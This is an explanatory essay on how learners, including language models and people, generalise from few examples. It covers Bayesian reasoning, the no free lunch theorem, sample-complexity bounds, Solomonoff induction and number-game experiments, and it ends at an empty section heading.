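# How far AI systems can generalise from very few examples

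## What it means to generalise from a few examples

Generalisation is the step from cases already seen to new ones. Machine learning has mostly relied on large samples for this, such as thousands of labelled photographs for each kind of object. Few-shot generalisation means performing a task after seeing a few examples of it, and one-shot generalisation means performing it after seeing only one. People often generalise this way. *Generalizing from a Few Examples* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a child who sees a few photos of a stranger and can then find that person among a large number of pictures.

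### A puzzle with more than one answer

A program takes a list of numbers and returns another list. Given 5, 9, it returns 9, 5. Given 3, 3, 4, it returns 4, 3, 3. What does it return given 1, 2, 3, 4, 5?

Someone who thinks the program reverses lists will answer 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, while someone who thinks it swaps only the first and last numbers will answer 5, 2, 3, 4, 1. Both rules fit both examples exactly, so the examples can't show which rule is right. They come from a puzzle with four examples near the start of *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026). One of the two examples left out here uses this same list and gives 5, 2, 3, 4, 1, so the swapping rule is right.

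Reversing and swapping are both hypotheses, meaning candidate rules that could have produced the observed examples. Underdetermination occurs when several hypotheses fit all the examples but disagree about new cases. Having several hypotheses does no harm if they never disagree. For example, Chen and colleagues also give the sequence −1, 1, −1, 1 and accept two formulas for its nth term, (−1)^n and cos(nπ). These formulas agree at every whole number n, so a learner loses nothing by picking either. Reversing and swapping, however, agree only on lists of up to three numbers. A thousand more examples with lists that short would not show which rule is right, but a single list of five different numbers would.

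How strongly should a learner believe each rule in the meantime? Bayes' rule is the standard way to work this out. It starts from a prior, which is how probable each hypothesis is held to be before the examples are seen. Say that a programmer has met many programs that reverse a list and few that swap its ends, and so gives reversing a prior of 0.8 and swapping 0.2 (the figures are invented). The rule then needs a likelihood, which is how probable the observed examples would be if a given hypothesis were true. Out of these two comes the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the examples:

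P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

Here h is a hypothesis and D is the examples. P(h) is the prior, P(D | h) is the likelihood and P(h | D) is the posterior. P(D) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

Both rules yield the two observed outputs with certainty, so both likelihoods are 1. The posterior for reversing is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8, the same as the prior, so the programmer has learned nothing from the two examples about which rule is right. The list of five then comes out as 5, 2, 3, 4, 1. If one printed pair in a hundred is a misprint that shows the other rule's answer, the likelihood of this output is 0.99 under swapping and 0.01 under reversing. This one example therefore raises the probability of swapping from 0.2 to (0.99 × 0.2) / (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8), or about 0.96.

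The calculation covers only the two rules on the programmer's list. Sorting from largest to smallest also fits the first two examples, and so does moving the last number to the front. By leaving these rules out, the programmer in effect gave them a prior of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, so no amount of evidence can raise their probability above zero.

The programmer's preference for reversing is an example of inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the examples equally well. A prior is an inductive bias written down as numbers. In most learning systems the bias is less visible, and may lie in the design of a network or the order in which a search tries candidate rules. "Bias" is a neutral term here. A learner with no preference between reversing and swapping could only guess at random on the third list. Chen and colleagues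 doubt that deep learning has any one bias that suits every task, and they attribute success on a given task to choosing a suitable one.

Solving the puzzle takes two kinds of reasoning. Finding the rule is induction, which goes from particular cases to a general conclusion that is at best probable. Applying the rule to a new list is deduction, which goes from the general to the particular and has a definite answer. Most few-shot tests, including the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a few pairs of grids illustrate a hidden transformation, require both but score only the final output. A system that finds the right rule but applies it incorrectly can therefore get the same score as one that never found the rule.

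### Two ways of counting the data

The human reader of the puzzle needed two or three examples by the obvious count, but had also spent years with numbers and lists. The number of examples an AI system needs is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean the examples given of the new task or all the data used to train the system beforehand, and the two counts can differ by a factor of a trillion or more.

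Wang and colleagues distinguish a system's examples of a task from its prior knowledge, meaning whatever it knows about the unknown rule before it sees those examples. They define few-shot learning by the examples alone, as machine learning in which the system's experience contains only a limited number of labelled examples for the target task. Prior knowledge has a separate column in their table of cases. In drug discovery, for instance, a system may have to predict whether a new molecule is toxic from the few laboratory tests that exist for it. Prior knowledge from a much larger number of tests on similar molecules makes the prediction possible.

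The second count is easy to overlook with language models, because the data goes into the model before the user arrives. This happens during pretraining, the large-scale training on general data that comes before the model is given the task in question. Developers measure the data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, or about 210 billion words at the paper's average of about 0.7 words per token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives 32 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 33 trillion for the larger, roughly 110 times GPT-3's figure. At the same ratio, that is over twenty trillion words, though the conversion is rough because different models divide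 text into tokens differently. If a user shows the larger model three examples of a new task and it carries on correctly, "three examples" and "33 trillion tokens" are both correct answers to how much data it took.

Sample efficiency is how few examples, or how little experience, a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. The term is incomplete unless it specifies which examples are counted. Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 had moved towards human sample efficiency at test time, when it is given a new task, but called its sample efficiency in pretraining poor because it was trained on far more text than a person takes in over a lifetime.

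Brown and colleagues left open how much a model learns from the task examples. At one extreme, it learns a new skill from them. At the other, it already learned the skill in pretraining and uses the examples only to identify which skill is wanted. Translation has to be near the second extreme, because nobody can learn French from ten sentence pairs. Brown and colleagues placed made-up tasks, such as unscrambling words or using a nonsense word after one definition, nearer the first. If a model can only identify skills it already has, it may fail at tasks unlike anything in its training data, whereas a model that learns from the examples might still succeed.

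### Where the examples go

An AI system can learn from examples with or without changing its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network that training sets. In in-context learning, the model adapts to examples in the prompt, the text that the user supplies, and its weights stay the same. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an already trained model. Around 2020, fine-tuning usually took between thousands and hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task.

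Brown and colleagues used "few-shot" only for in-context learning, usually with 10 to 100 examples, and "zero-shot" for an instruction with no examples. Wang and colleagues use "few-shot" for any method that works from few labelled examples, including methods that change the weights. The broader use is more convenient because the number of examples doesn't determine whether the weights change. A developer can fine-tune a model on three examples or put a great many in a prompt. GPT-3's limit of about 100 came from its context window, the amount of text it could take in at once, which was 2,048 tokens. The DeepSeek-V4 models have a window of one million tokens, which would fit thousands of examples of the same length, perhaps tens of thousands.

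In-context learning need not involve a stated rule either. Chen and colleagues class it as a form of analogical reasoning, which goes directly from particular cases to another particular case. A model may continue the list puzzle correctly without ever forming a rule like "swap the ends", and we can't tell from one correct output whether it formed one.

Test cases are out-of-distribution when they come from a different source or follow a different pattern than the training data. A list of fifty numbers would be out-of-distribution for someone who had practised on lists of two and three. For a pretrained model, the training data can mean the task examples or the pretraining text, and whether a test case is out-of-distribution for the pretraining text is often a guess. For example, GPT-3 gained more from examples on WebQuestions than on TriviaQA, another set of trivia questions. On TriviaQA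 it scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with a few dozen. On WebQuestions it scored 14.4% with none, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with several. Brown and colleagues raise the possibility, which is plausible, that the questions in WebQuestions or the style of their answers were out-of-distribution for GPT-3 and that the examples let it adapt.

### From one-shot learning to reasoning models

In the 2010s, learning from one or a few examples was a specialised problem with its own methods. *A Survey on Machine Learning from Few Samples* (2020) cites matching networks, prototypical networks and model-agnostic meta-learning, among others. In the usual test, a system received N classes of image with K labelled examples of each, so "5-way-1-shot" meant five classes with one picture per class. Many of the methods relied on meta-learning, or training on many small tasks so that the system could use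 what they had in common to learn a new one. Results on particular tests improved, but shortly before GPT-3 appeared, Wang and colleagues wrote that the AI techniques of the time could not generalise rapidly from a few examples.

GPT-3 changed how the problem looked, mainly because nobody had built it for any of the tasks it was tested on. Brown and colleagues put some worked examples into the prompt, followed by an unfinished one, and let the model continue the text. On SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model, had reached 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples. However, the best fine-tuned system of the time scored 89.0, and GPT-3 did no better than chance on one of the eight tasks, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021),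 an outside account, reported the same mixed results and added that GPT-2, a predecessor over a hundred times smaller, had mostly lacked the few-shot behaviour.

The tests that Brown and colleagues invented are more telling, because pretraining was unlikely to have covered them. In one, the model had to restore a word after someone had inserted a random symbol or space between all its letters. GPT-3 got 8% right with no examples, 45% with one and about 67% with a hundred, which looks like learning from the prompt. In another, it had to restore a word spelled backwards, and it stayed below 1% however many examples it got. A person would find the second rule no harder to guess than the first. GPT-3 read text in tokens that mostly spanned several letters, which made any task on single letters awkward, but this alone does not explain why it did so much worse on reversed words.

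Arithmetic showed failures of the other sort. Given a few examples, GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time and five-digit numbers about 10% of the time. Memorisation can hardly explain the successes, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions. In many of the errors, the model had failed to carry a 1, which suggests that it had more trouble applying the rule, a matter of deduction, than finding it. More examples did not always help, either. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the score fell from 76.2% with no examples to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with several, perhaps because the model needed more than one to recognise the format.

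Since late 2024 the leading developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer. The first widely known one was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes training it by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards for successful attempts) to produce a long chain of thought before each reply. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training method in detail. The model generates 16 answers to each question, fixed rules score each answer, chiefly on whether the final result is correct, and the model's weights are adjusted to make answers that scored above the group's average more likely. R1-Zero, the version trained without human-written solutions to imitate, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, and its responses grew longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches. Worked examples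 in the prompt may matter less for such models. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) advises users to avoid few-shot prompts with R1 because they lower its performance on complex tasks, but this is a usage tip and therefore weak evidence.

A model that can write out candidate rules and test each against the examples should do better at puzzles like the one with the lists. It could notice that sorting also fits, as does moving the last number to the front, which a hurried reader might miss. But thinking longer won't let it rule out reversing, because nothing in 5, 9 or 3, 3, 4 does so. If it still has a good reason to answer 5, 2, 3, 4, 1, that reason must come from outside the two examples. When do a few examples suffice, and what supplies the missing information?

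## What a small sample cannot settle without assumptions

Without assumptions to fill in what the examples leave out, a learner can do no better than guess on cases it hasn't seen. Computer scientists call this the no free lunch theorem, and anyone can check it by counting if the problem is small enough.

### Counting the rules that survive

Say that someone wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will taste good from three yes-or-no features: whether it is hot, whether it is bright in colour and whether it smells. The example is from Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*. Three features make 2^3 = 8 possible bowls. A rule gives each bowl a 1 for tasty or a 0 for not tasty, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules, which are all the Boolean functions of three bits. Now the eater tries five of the eight bowls and dislikes them all. Only eight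 of the 256 rules fit, one for each way of labelling the three untasted bowls:

| Untasted bowl | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot, dull, smelly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| hot, bright, odourless | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| hot, bright, smelly | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every row has four 0s and four 1s. The eater may well expect the other three bowls to be bad too. That prediction is right about all three bowls under one of the eight rules, two bowls under three rules, one bowl under three rules, and none under the remaining rule. The average is 1.5 out of 3. Any other prediction, including that all three will be delicious, has the same average. Further tasting doesn't help, because after seven bowls two rules are left and they disagree about the eighth.

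Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that all learning algorithms perform equally well when errors are counted only on inputs outside the training examples and averaged over all possible problems. One of his examples is cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing whichever algorithm makes the fewest errors on examples held back from training. On average, it does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the algorithm with the most errors.

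In Bayesian terms, the averaging gives each rule a prior of 1/256. This uniform prior is itself an assumption, because it makes the label of each bowl a separate coin toss, and seven tosses give no information about the eighth. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore object that Wolpert in effect assumed that learning is impossible. Wolpert's defence was that a different prior could favour one algorithm as easily as its rival. That is true, but it gives no reason to pick the uniform prior either.

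They still accept a weaker claim that needs no averaging. Any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Whatever an algorithm predicts for the three untasted bowls, one of the rules A to H gives the opposite answer for all three. If that rule is true, the algorithm gets every bowl wrong, while an algorithm that always outputs that rule gets every bowl right. This is enough to show that every such learner needs an inductive bias and that the bias will sometimes be wrong.

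The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised the same difficulty decades earlier with an invented colour word. An object is "grue" if someone observes it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody observes it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they disagree about the colour of emeralds first seen after the date. Finding more green emeralds before then would not help to decide between the two claims, because each one would fit both.

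Goodman argued that grue can't be rejected as artificial just because its definition mentions a date. He defined "bleen" the other way round, as blue if first observed before the date and green otherwise. Someone who had grown up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if first observed before the date, and bleen otherwise", and would find green the artificial word. Goodman's own solution was that people should extend the predicates they have used successfully in past predictions. This favours green, but it relies on the history of the predicates, which can't be learned from the emeralds alone.

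### Real problems are not random

The usual reply to the no free lunch theorem is that real problems aren't drawn uniformly from all possible problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) tests this claim using compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of data is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that outputs it. Hardly any strings of bits have a program much shorter than themselves, and at most one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. If real labels were random, they would therefore almost never compress much.

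Goldblum and colleagues found that the labels in real datasets can often be compressed. They trained neural networks on tables of data and on photographs, then used each network's predicted probabilities to encode the correct labels. For most of the tables and for the photographs, the encoded labels and the compressed network together took up much less space than the plain labels, so the researchers could rule out random labelling with very high confidence. They also proved a no free lunch theorem for random labels: when the dataset is large, no classifier of bounded size can do appreciably better than chance, even on the data it was fitted to.

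In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues took tables from unrelated fields, laid each row out as a small picture and gave the pictures to a network designed for photographs. The network still predicted well, although the pictures had no spatial structure for it to use. The researchers attributed this to a preference for simple functions, which they also found in language models, even untrained ones.

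This is good evidence that a uniform prior is wrong for the problems people give to machines, and that a single learner biased towards simplicity can handle many of them. But the evidence is empirical. Researchers may have collected these datasets because they expected to find a pattern, and concluding that the next dataset will have one too is itself an induction. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, Wolpert never denied that some problems are more likely than others in the real world. He was asking what anyone could prove without assuming that.

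The finding also helps little when there are only a handful of examples. A network itself takes space to describe, so it reduces the total only when it shortens a great many labels. The five oatmeal labels take five bits, fewer than any program that might predict them. Although real problems tend to be simple, the eater still can't tell which of the rules A to H to believe unless someone also specifies which of them count as simple.

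### How many examples a guarantee takes

If assumptions limit the possible rules to a finite list, we can calculate how many examples are enough. Let H be the list and |H| the number of hypotheses on it. Suppose the true rule is on the list, the examples come independently from the same source as the later test cases, and the learner picks any hypothesis that fits all m examples. Call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases.

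A bad hypothesis fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε, and fits all m with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H| × e^(−εm). To keep this chance down to δ, the learner needs

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Twenty yes-or-no choices can produce 2^20 hypotheses, about a million. For a list of that size, with an allowed error of 10% (ε = 0.1) and a 5% chance of failure (δ = 0.05), m must be at least 10 × (13.86 + 3.00) = 168.6, so 169 examples are enough.

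The length of the list matters little, because the formula uses only its logarithm. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds about seven examples, whereas halving the permitted error doubles the total to 338. But the list of all possible rules is so long that even its logarithm is large. For the oatmeal, with all 256 rules allowed, the formula gives 86 tastings, although only eight different bowls exist. An eater who samples that many times will have tried nearly every bowl that is at all common, and will hardly need to generalise. The guarantee is therefore compatible with the no free lunch theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe many standard learning methods as taking two inputs, the data and a chosen set of hypotheses, and the assumption lies in the choice of hypotheses.

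The figure of 169 is a worst case, because it has to hold whichever rule on the list is true and wherever the examples come from, even if the learner always picks the worst hypothesis that still fits them. If the examples were luckier or better chosen, and each eliminated half of the remaining rules, twenty would be enough to leave only one.

The formula also gives the number of examples needed for a guarantee, and a learner can be right with far fewer. For a learner with a single hypothesis, fixed in advance, the formula still gives 30 examples, because it takes about that many correct predictions in a row to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no more than 10%. If the hypothesis happens to be true, the learner was right before it saw any examples.

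A prior makes it possible to guarantee good guesses more cheaply. Instead of dividing the permitted chance of failure equally among the hypotheses, we can give each hypothesis h a share in proportion to its prior P(h). The term ln|H| then becomes ln(1/P(h)). A rule with a prior of one in four needs 44 examples, and a rule with a prior of one in a billion needs 238. Goldblum and colleagues use a related bound for cases in which no rule fits perfectly:

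error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

This is more demanding. With a million equally probable hypotheses and the same δ, bringing the last term down to 0.1 takes 843 examples.

These numbers all depend on the test cases coming from the same source as the examples. A learner trained only on the short lists in the earlier puzzle could satisfy the guarantee by choosing either reversing or swapping, but it might then get every longer list wrong.

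### Weighting every program by its length

A finite list may leave out the true rule. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed to leave out nothing that a computer could produce. The task is to predict the next bit of a sequence, and the hypotheses are all the programs for a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives the modern form of the method. The weight of a sequence x is

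M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits and the sum covers the programs whose output begins with x, without counting any that merely extend another. One can picture someone typing a program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of ten bits comes up with probability 1/1,024, and M(x) is the probability that the machine's output starts with x. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. If the only two programs left were one of 10 bits that continues with 1 and one of 13 bits that continues with 0, the first would weigh eight times as much and the prediction would be 1 with probability 8/9.

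The method is attractive because its total error is bounded. Suppose that a program of L bits produces the true sequence. That program belongs to the sum at every step, so M(x) can't fall below 2^(−L), however long x becomes. Each step multiplies M by the probability that the method gave to the bit that came next. If the method gave the wrong bit the higher probability, the right one had a probability of at most one half, so M at least halved. M can't halve more than L times without falling below 2^(−L), so the method makes at most L wrong predictions on the endless sequence. Solomonoff proved a similar result for sequences with an element of chance. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* states that the Kolmogorov complexity of the true distribution bounds the total expected squared error.

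The bound guarantees little for small samples. If the true program is 100 bits long, the bound allows 100 mistakes, and all of them could come in the first 100 predictions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which generally favours the approach, concedes that it may be optimal only in the long run and that other methods may do better on short sequences. It suggests taking previous knowledge into account as a remedy.

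Nobody can run the method either, because some programs never halt and no general procedure can tell which. A better algorithm would not solve this, since the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method can learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor and choosing, at each step, a next bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, and the predictor never does better on it than a coin toss.

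A rule's weight also depends on the choice of machine, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. On a machine with grue and bleen built in, the grue rule is the shorter one. Any universal machine can simulate any other using an interpreter of fixed length, so program lengths differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. If the interpreter takes 500 bits, the relative weight of two rules may differ between machines by an enormous factor, which twenty observations can do little to correct. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a poor enough choice of machine makes the error bound itself arbitrarily large.

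Solomonoff predictors based on different universal machines do converge on the same predictions as data accumulate, in a certain probabilistic sense. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) challenges this defence of the method. Anyone who uses the method has to replace it with a computable approximation, and the approximations need not converge. This is a serious long-term problem, but it hardly matters when there are only five observations, because convergence in the limit doesn't help with so few.

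Sterkenburg also doubts that the method supports Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses. The proof of the error bound supports his doubt, because it used only the fact that the true program has some weight. If that weight is w, the bound is log₂(1/w) mistakes, however w was chosen. A prior that favoured long programs over some short ones would have a bound of the same form. Sterkenburg concludes that the practical advice amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and that it is more useful to ask which biases a learner has and where they are appropriate.

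### When more data of the same kind never helps

Some questions, which statisticians call unidentifiable, stay open however much data comes in, because two hypotheses give every possible observation the same probability. The posterior odds between them then always equal the prior odds.

Data on how two variables vary together often can't show which one causes the other. For example, two gauges on a machine might each read high half the time and agree 80% of the time (the figures are invented). Perhaps the left gauge drives the right one, which copies it with 80% reliability, or perhaps the right one drives the left. On either hypothesis, both gauges read high 40% of the time, both read low 40% of the time, and each of the two mixed readings occurs 10% of the time. Even a million paired readings would be equally likely under both hypotheses. Extra assumptions, for instance about the form of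 the noise, can sometimes break the tie.

Intervening on the gauges can show whether the left one drives the right, which even a million passive observations could not. If an engineer holds the left gauge at high, the right one should read high 80% of the time if the left drives it, and 50% of the time if it doesn't. If the right gauge reads high in 16 out of 20 such trials, the odds that the left gauge is the cause rise by a factor of about 47.

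Preferences are harder still to infer from behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's mistakes and biases. Someone who loses at chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and succeeded. Even if an observer knew the person's full policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, any reward function would be compatible with it, because some planner would turn that reward function into exactly the same behaviour.

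Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a preference for simple explanations does not solve this problem, although it does solve many no free lunch results. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. Nobody would accept the explanation that a person wants nothing and simply acts this way, or that the person wants only to perform each action they do perform. Yet a short program can build either explanation from the person's policy, so both are about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing an explanation is just as easy, so if a sensible account has the person pursuing certain goals with certain biases, an account in which they have the opposite goals and act against them is almost as simple.

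These proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, so the choice of machine matters here too. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, in which case a simplicity prior would favour the absurd ones. They support this conjecture by pointing to the amount of detail needed to describe human biases and the long failure to find a simple theory of rationality, which is suggestive but far from a proof. The main result doesn't need the conjecture, since a simplicity prior can't reliably distinguish a person's goals from their opposites when the two are nearly tied in complexity.

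People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions go beyond simplicity and are not learned from observation. Asking the person what they want does not remove the need for such assumptions, because the answer is one more piece of behaviour, which the complete policy already includes. The observer can learn from it what the person wants only by assuming that people usually try to tell the truth about what they want.

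## How prior knowledge lets a few examples settle a rule

Psychologists use a task called the number game to study how people generalise from a few examples. A computer program accepts whole numbers up to 100 that fit a simple rule. The player sees one or more accepted numbers and judges which others the program would accept. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum tested eight people. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the other powers of two as almost certain to be accepted and the remaining numbers as almost impossible, even though "even numbers" and "all numbers under 80" fit the four examples just as well.

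### Why the smaller rule wins

Suppose the rule is either "powers of two" or "even numbers", and the program picks its examples at random from the numbers it accepts. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and fifty even numbers up to 100, so the program shows 16 with probability 1/6 under the first rule and 1/50 under the second. Seeing 16 therefore favours powers of two by 50 to 6, or about 8.3 to 1. Each further example that fits both rules multiplies the ratio by 8.3, so 16, 8, 2 and 64 together favour powers of two by about 4,800 to 1. In other words, four random even numbers would all be powers of two only about once in 4,800 tries.

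For n examples X and a rule h that accepts |h| numbers, the likelihood is

P(X | h) = 1/|h|^n

if h accepts all the examples, and 0 if it doesn't. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. Among the rules that fit, it favours those that accept fewer numbers, and the preference grows exponentially with the number of examples. Reversing and swapping, in the puzzle with the lists, had equal likelihoods. In the number game the rule also determines which examples turn up, so the absence of numbers like 10 and 38 is evidence too.

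Without a prior, the size principle would favour rules that merely list the examples. The rule "2, 8, 16, 64 and nothing else" accepts only four numbers, so its likelihood is about five times that of "powers of two". People ignore it because it is a very odd rule. If they consider it a thousand times less probable than "powers of two" before seeing any examples, "powers of two" is still about 200 times more probable afterwards.

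Tenenbaum's Bayesian model of the game has 5,083 hypotheses. It splits the prior equally between 33 mathematical properties, such as squares, multiples of five and numbers ending in 6, and all the intervals, such as "between 12 and 20". To judge a new number, the model adds up the posteriors of the hypotheses that include it. After 16 alone, many hypotheses are still plausible, including squares, multiples of eight and a large number of intervals, so the model's predictions are graded. People's predictions were also graded, with 8 judged more likely than 9, and 17 more likely than 87. The other three examples then eliminate most of the alternatives (8 is not a square, and 2 is not a multiple of eight), and powers of two covers far fewer numbers than the other rules that remain. When the examples were 16, 23, 19 and 20, which share no simple property, people instead accepted numbers up to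 two or three beyond either end of the range.

The model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings, against 74% for a version without the size principle. Eight people are a small sample, and Tenenbaum could adjust two of the model's settings. However, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, found the same tendency in judgements from 606 people. The more examples people saw, the more strongly they favoured the smallest rule that fitted, though not as strongly as a Bayesian model did.

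### When the examples are not a random draw

This reasoning depends on how the examples are chosen. Suppose the player chooses 16, 8, 2 and 64, and the program answers "yes" to each. Under either rule, all four answers were certain to be "yes", so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1 rather than 4,800 to 1. The player has learned nothing about which of the two rules is right, and would do better to try 10. Researchers call it "strong sampling" when examples are drawn at random from those that fit the rule, and "weak sampling" when they are selected independently of the rule.

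A learner often can't tell how the examples were chosen. Suppose there is a 1% chance (an invented figure) that whoever supplied the numbers likes powers of two and would have picked from those six under either rule. The four examples then favour powers of two by only about 98 to 1, because if the other rule is true, the supplier's preference explains getting four powers of two better than chance does. More examples of the same kind hardly help, since the ratio can never exceed 100 to 1.

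People take some account of how examples were sampled. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people followed the size principle more often when the task made strong sampling explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified. Even then they did not follow it consistently, so the Bayesian model describes an ideal that people only approximate.

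### Language models in the number game

Padmanabhan and colleagues also gave the game to five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked a plain question, most of the models showed no clear preference for smaller rules. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, answered "yes" 85% of the time, compared with 24% for people. The researchers then added a list of each number's properties to the prompt, for example that 64 is even, a square and a power of two. GPT-4o then favoured the smallest rule about as strongly as people did. It had answered correctly about nearly all of these properties when asked directly, so its difficulty was apparently in applying the right hypotheses to the game. But the list also showed which properties mattered, and supplying that information is a large part of what a prior does.

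Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, tested o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. After one example, it accepted little besides the example itself, while people generalised to nearby numbers and to numbers that shared a property with it. By four examples, its answers were about as close to the Bayesian model's as people's were. The variant of the Bayesian model that best matched o1-mini had no prior and chose the hypothesis with the highest likelihood. This would explain the caution, because the smallest rule that fits the examples has the highest likelihood. If the only example is 16, that rule is "16 and nothing else", and only a prior can make it less probable than a broader rule.

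All the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and Bazigaran and Sohn asked for direct yes-or-no answers, so the results are weak evidence of how newer models would do.

### Learning a prior from earlier tasks

Tenenbaum wrote the number-game prior by hand. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, showed how a learner can acquire such a prior from earlier tasks of the same kind. They took their main example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone draws twenty marbles from each of twenty bags and finds that ten bags yield only black marbles and ten only white. After that, one black marble from a new bag is enough to conclude that nearly all the marbles in that bag are black. Goodman called a belief such as "every bag is uniform in colour" an overhypothesis, because it limits the hypotheses worth considering for any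 one bag.

The model of Kemp and colleagues learns on two levels at once. On the lower level, it estimates the share of black marbles in each bag. On the upper level, it estimates two numbers that describe the whole stack: β, the average share of black marbles across bags, and α, which is small if each bag tends to be uniform and large if the bags all have much the same mixture. For given values of α and β, the expected share of black marbles in a new bag after one black draw is

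(αβ + 1) / (α + 1)

If a learner fixes α at 1 and β at 0.5, the answer is 0.75, whatever the earlier bags contained. A learner that estimates α from twenty uniform bags gets a very small value. An α of 0.02 gives 0.99, the share Kemp and colleagues report for their model. If every earlier bag had been about a quarter black, α would be large. With α = 20 and β = 0.25, the formula gives 0.29, so the learner would have learned very little from the one black marble.

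How the learner spreads its experience matters too. Kemp and colleagues compared ways of drawing 64 marbles from uniform bags. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, a learner finds out a lot about those bags but little about bags in general. With one marble from each of 64 bags, it can't tell whether any bag is uniform. The model learned most about uniformity from two marbles from each of 32 bags. Meta-learning relies on similar breadth, since it trains on many small tasks. Pretraining may also supply a language model with priors, although the text isn't neatly sorted into tasks.

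Children seem to learn in a similar way. Kemp and colleagues cite an experiment in which 17-month-olds spent eight weeks with toys from four invented categories, two toys per category. Toys with the same name had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. The children then saw one object from a new category and had to choose another of the same kind from three objects, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. They chose the shape match 70% of the time, and 65% in a repeat of the experiment, although children don't normally show this preference even at 19 months. The model made the same choice after training on the same eight toys. But when the experimenters left out the names, the children did not extend the preference to new categories. The model predicts that they should have, provided they understood which toys belonged together.

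A model that learns its prior still needs assumptions. This one starts with a prior over α and β that Kemp and colleagues chose, though they report that its exact setting made little difference to the overall pattern of results. The examples can also fit more than one higher-level rule. Twenty bags, each all black or all white, support both "every bag is uniform" and "every bag is either all black or all white". If a green marble comes out of the next bag, a learner with the first rule will expect the rest to be green, while a learner with the second will have no basis for a prediction.

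### One look at a new letter

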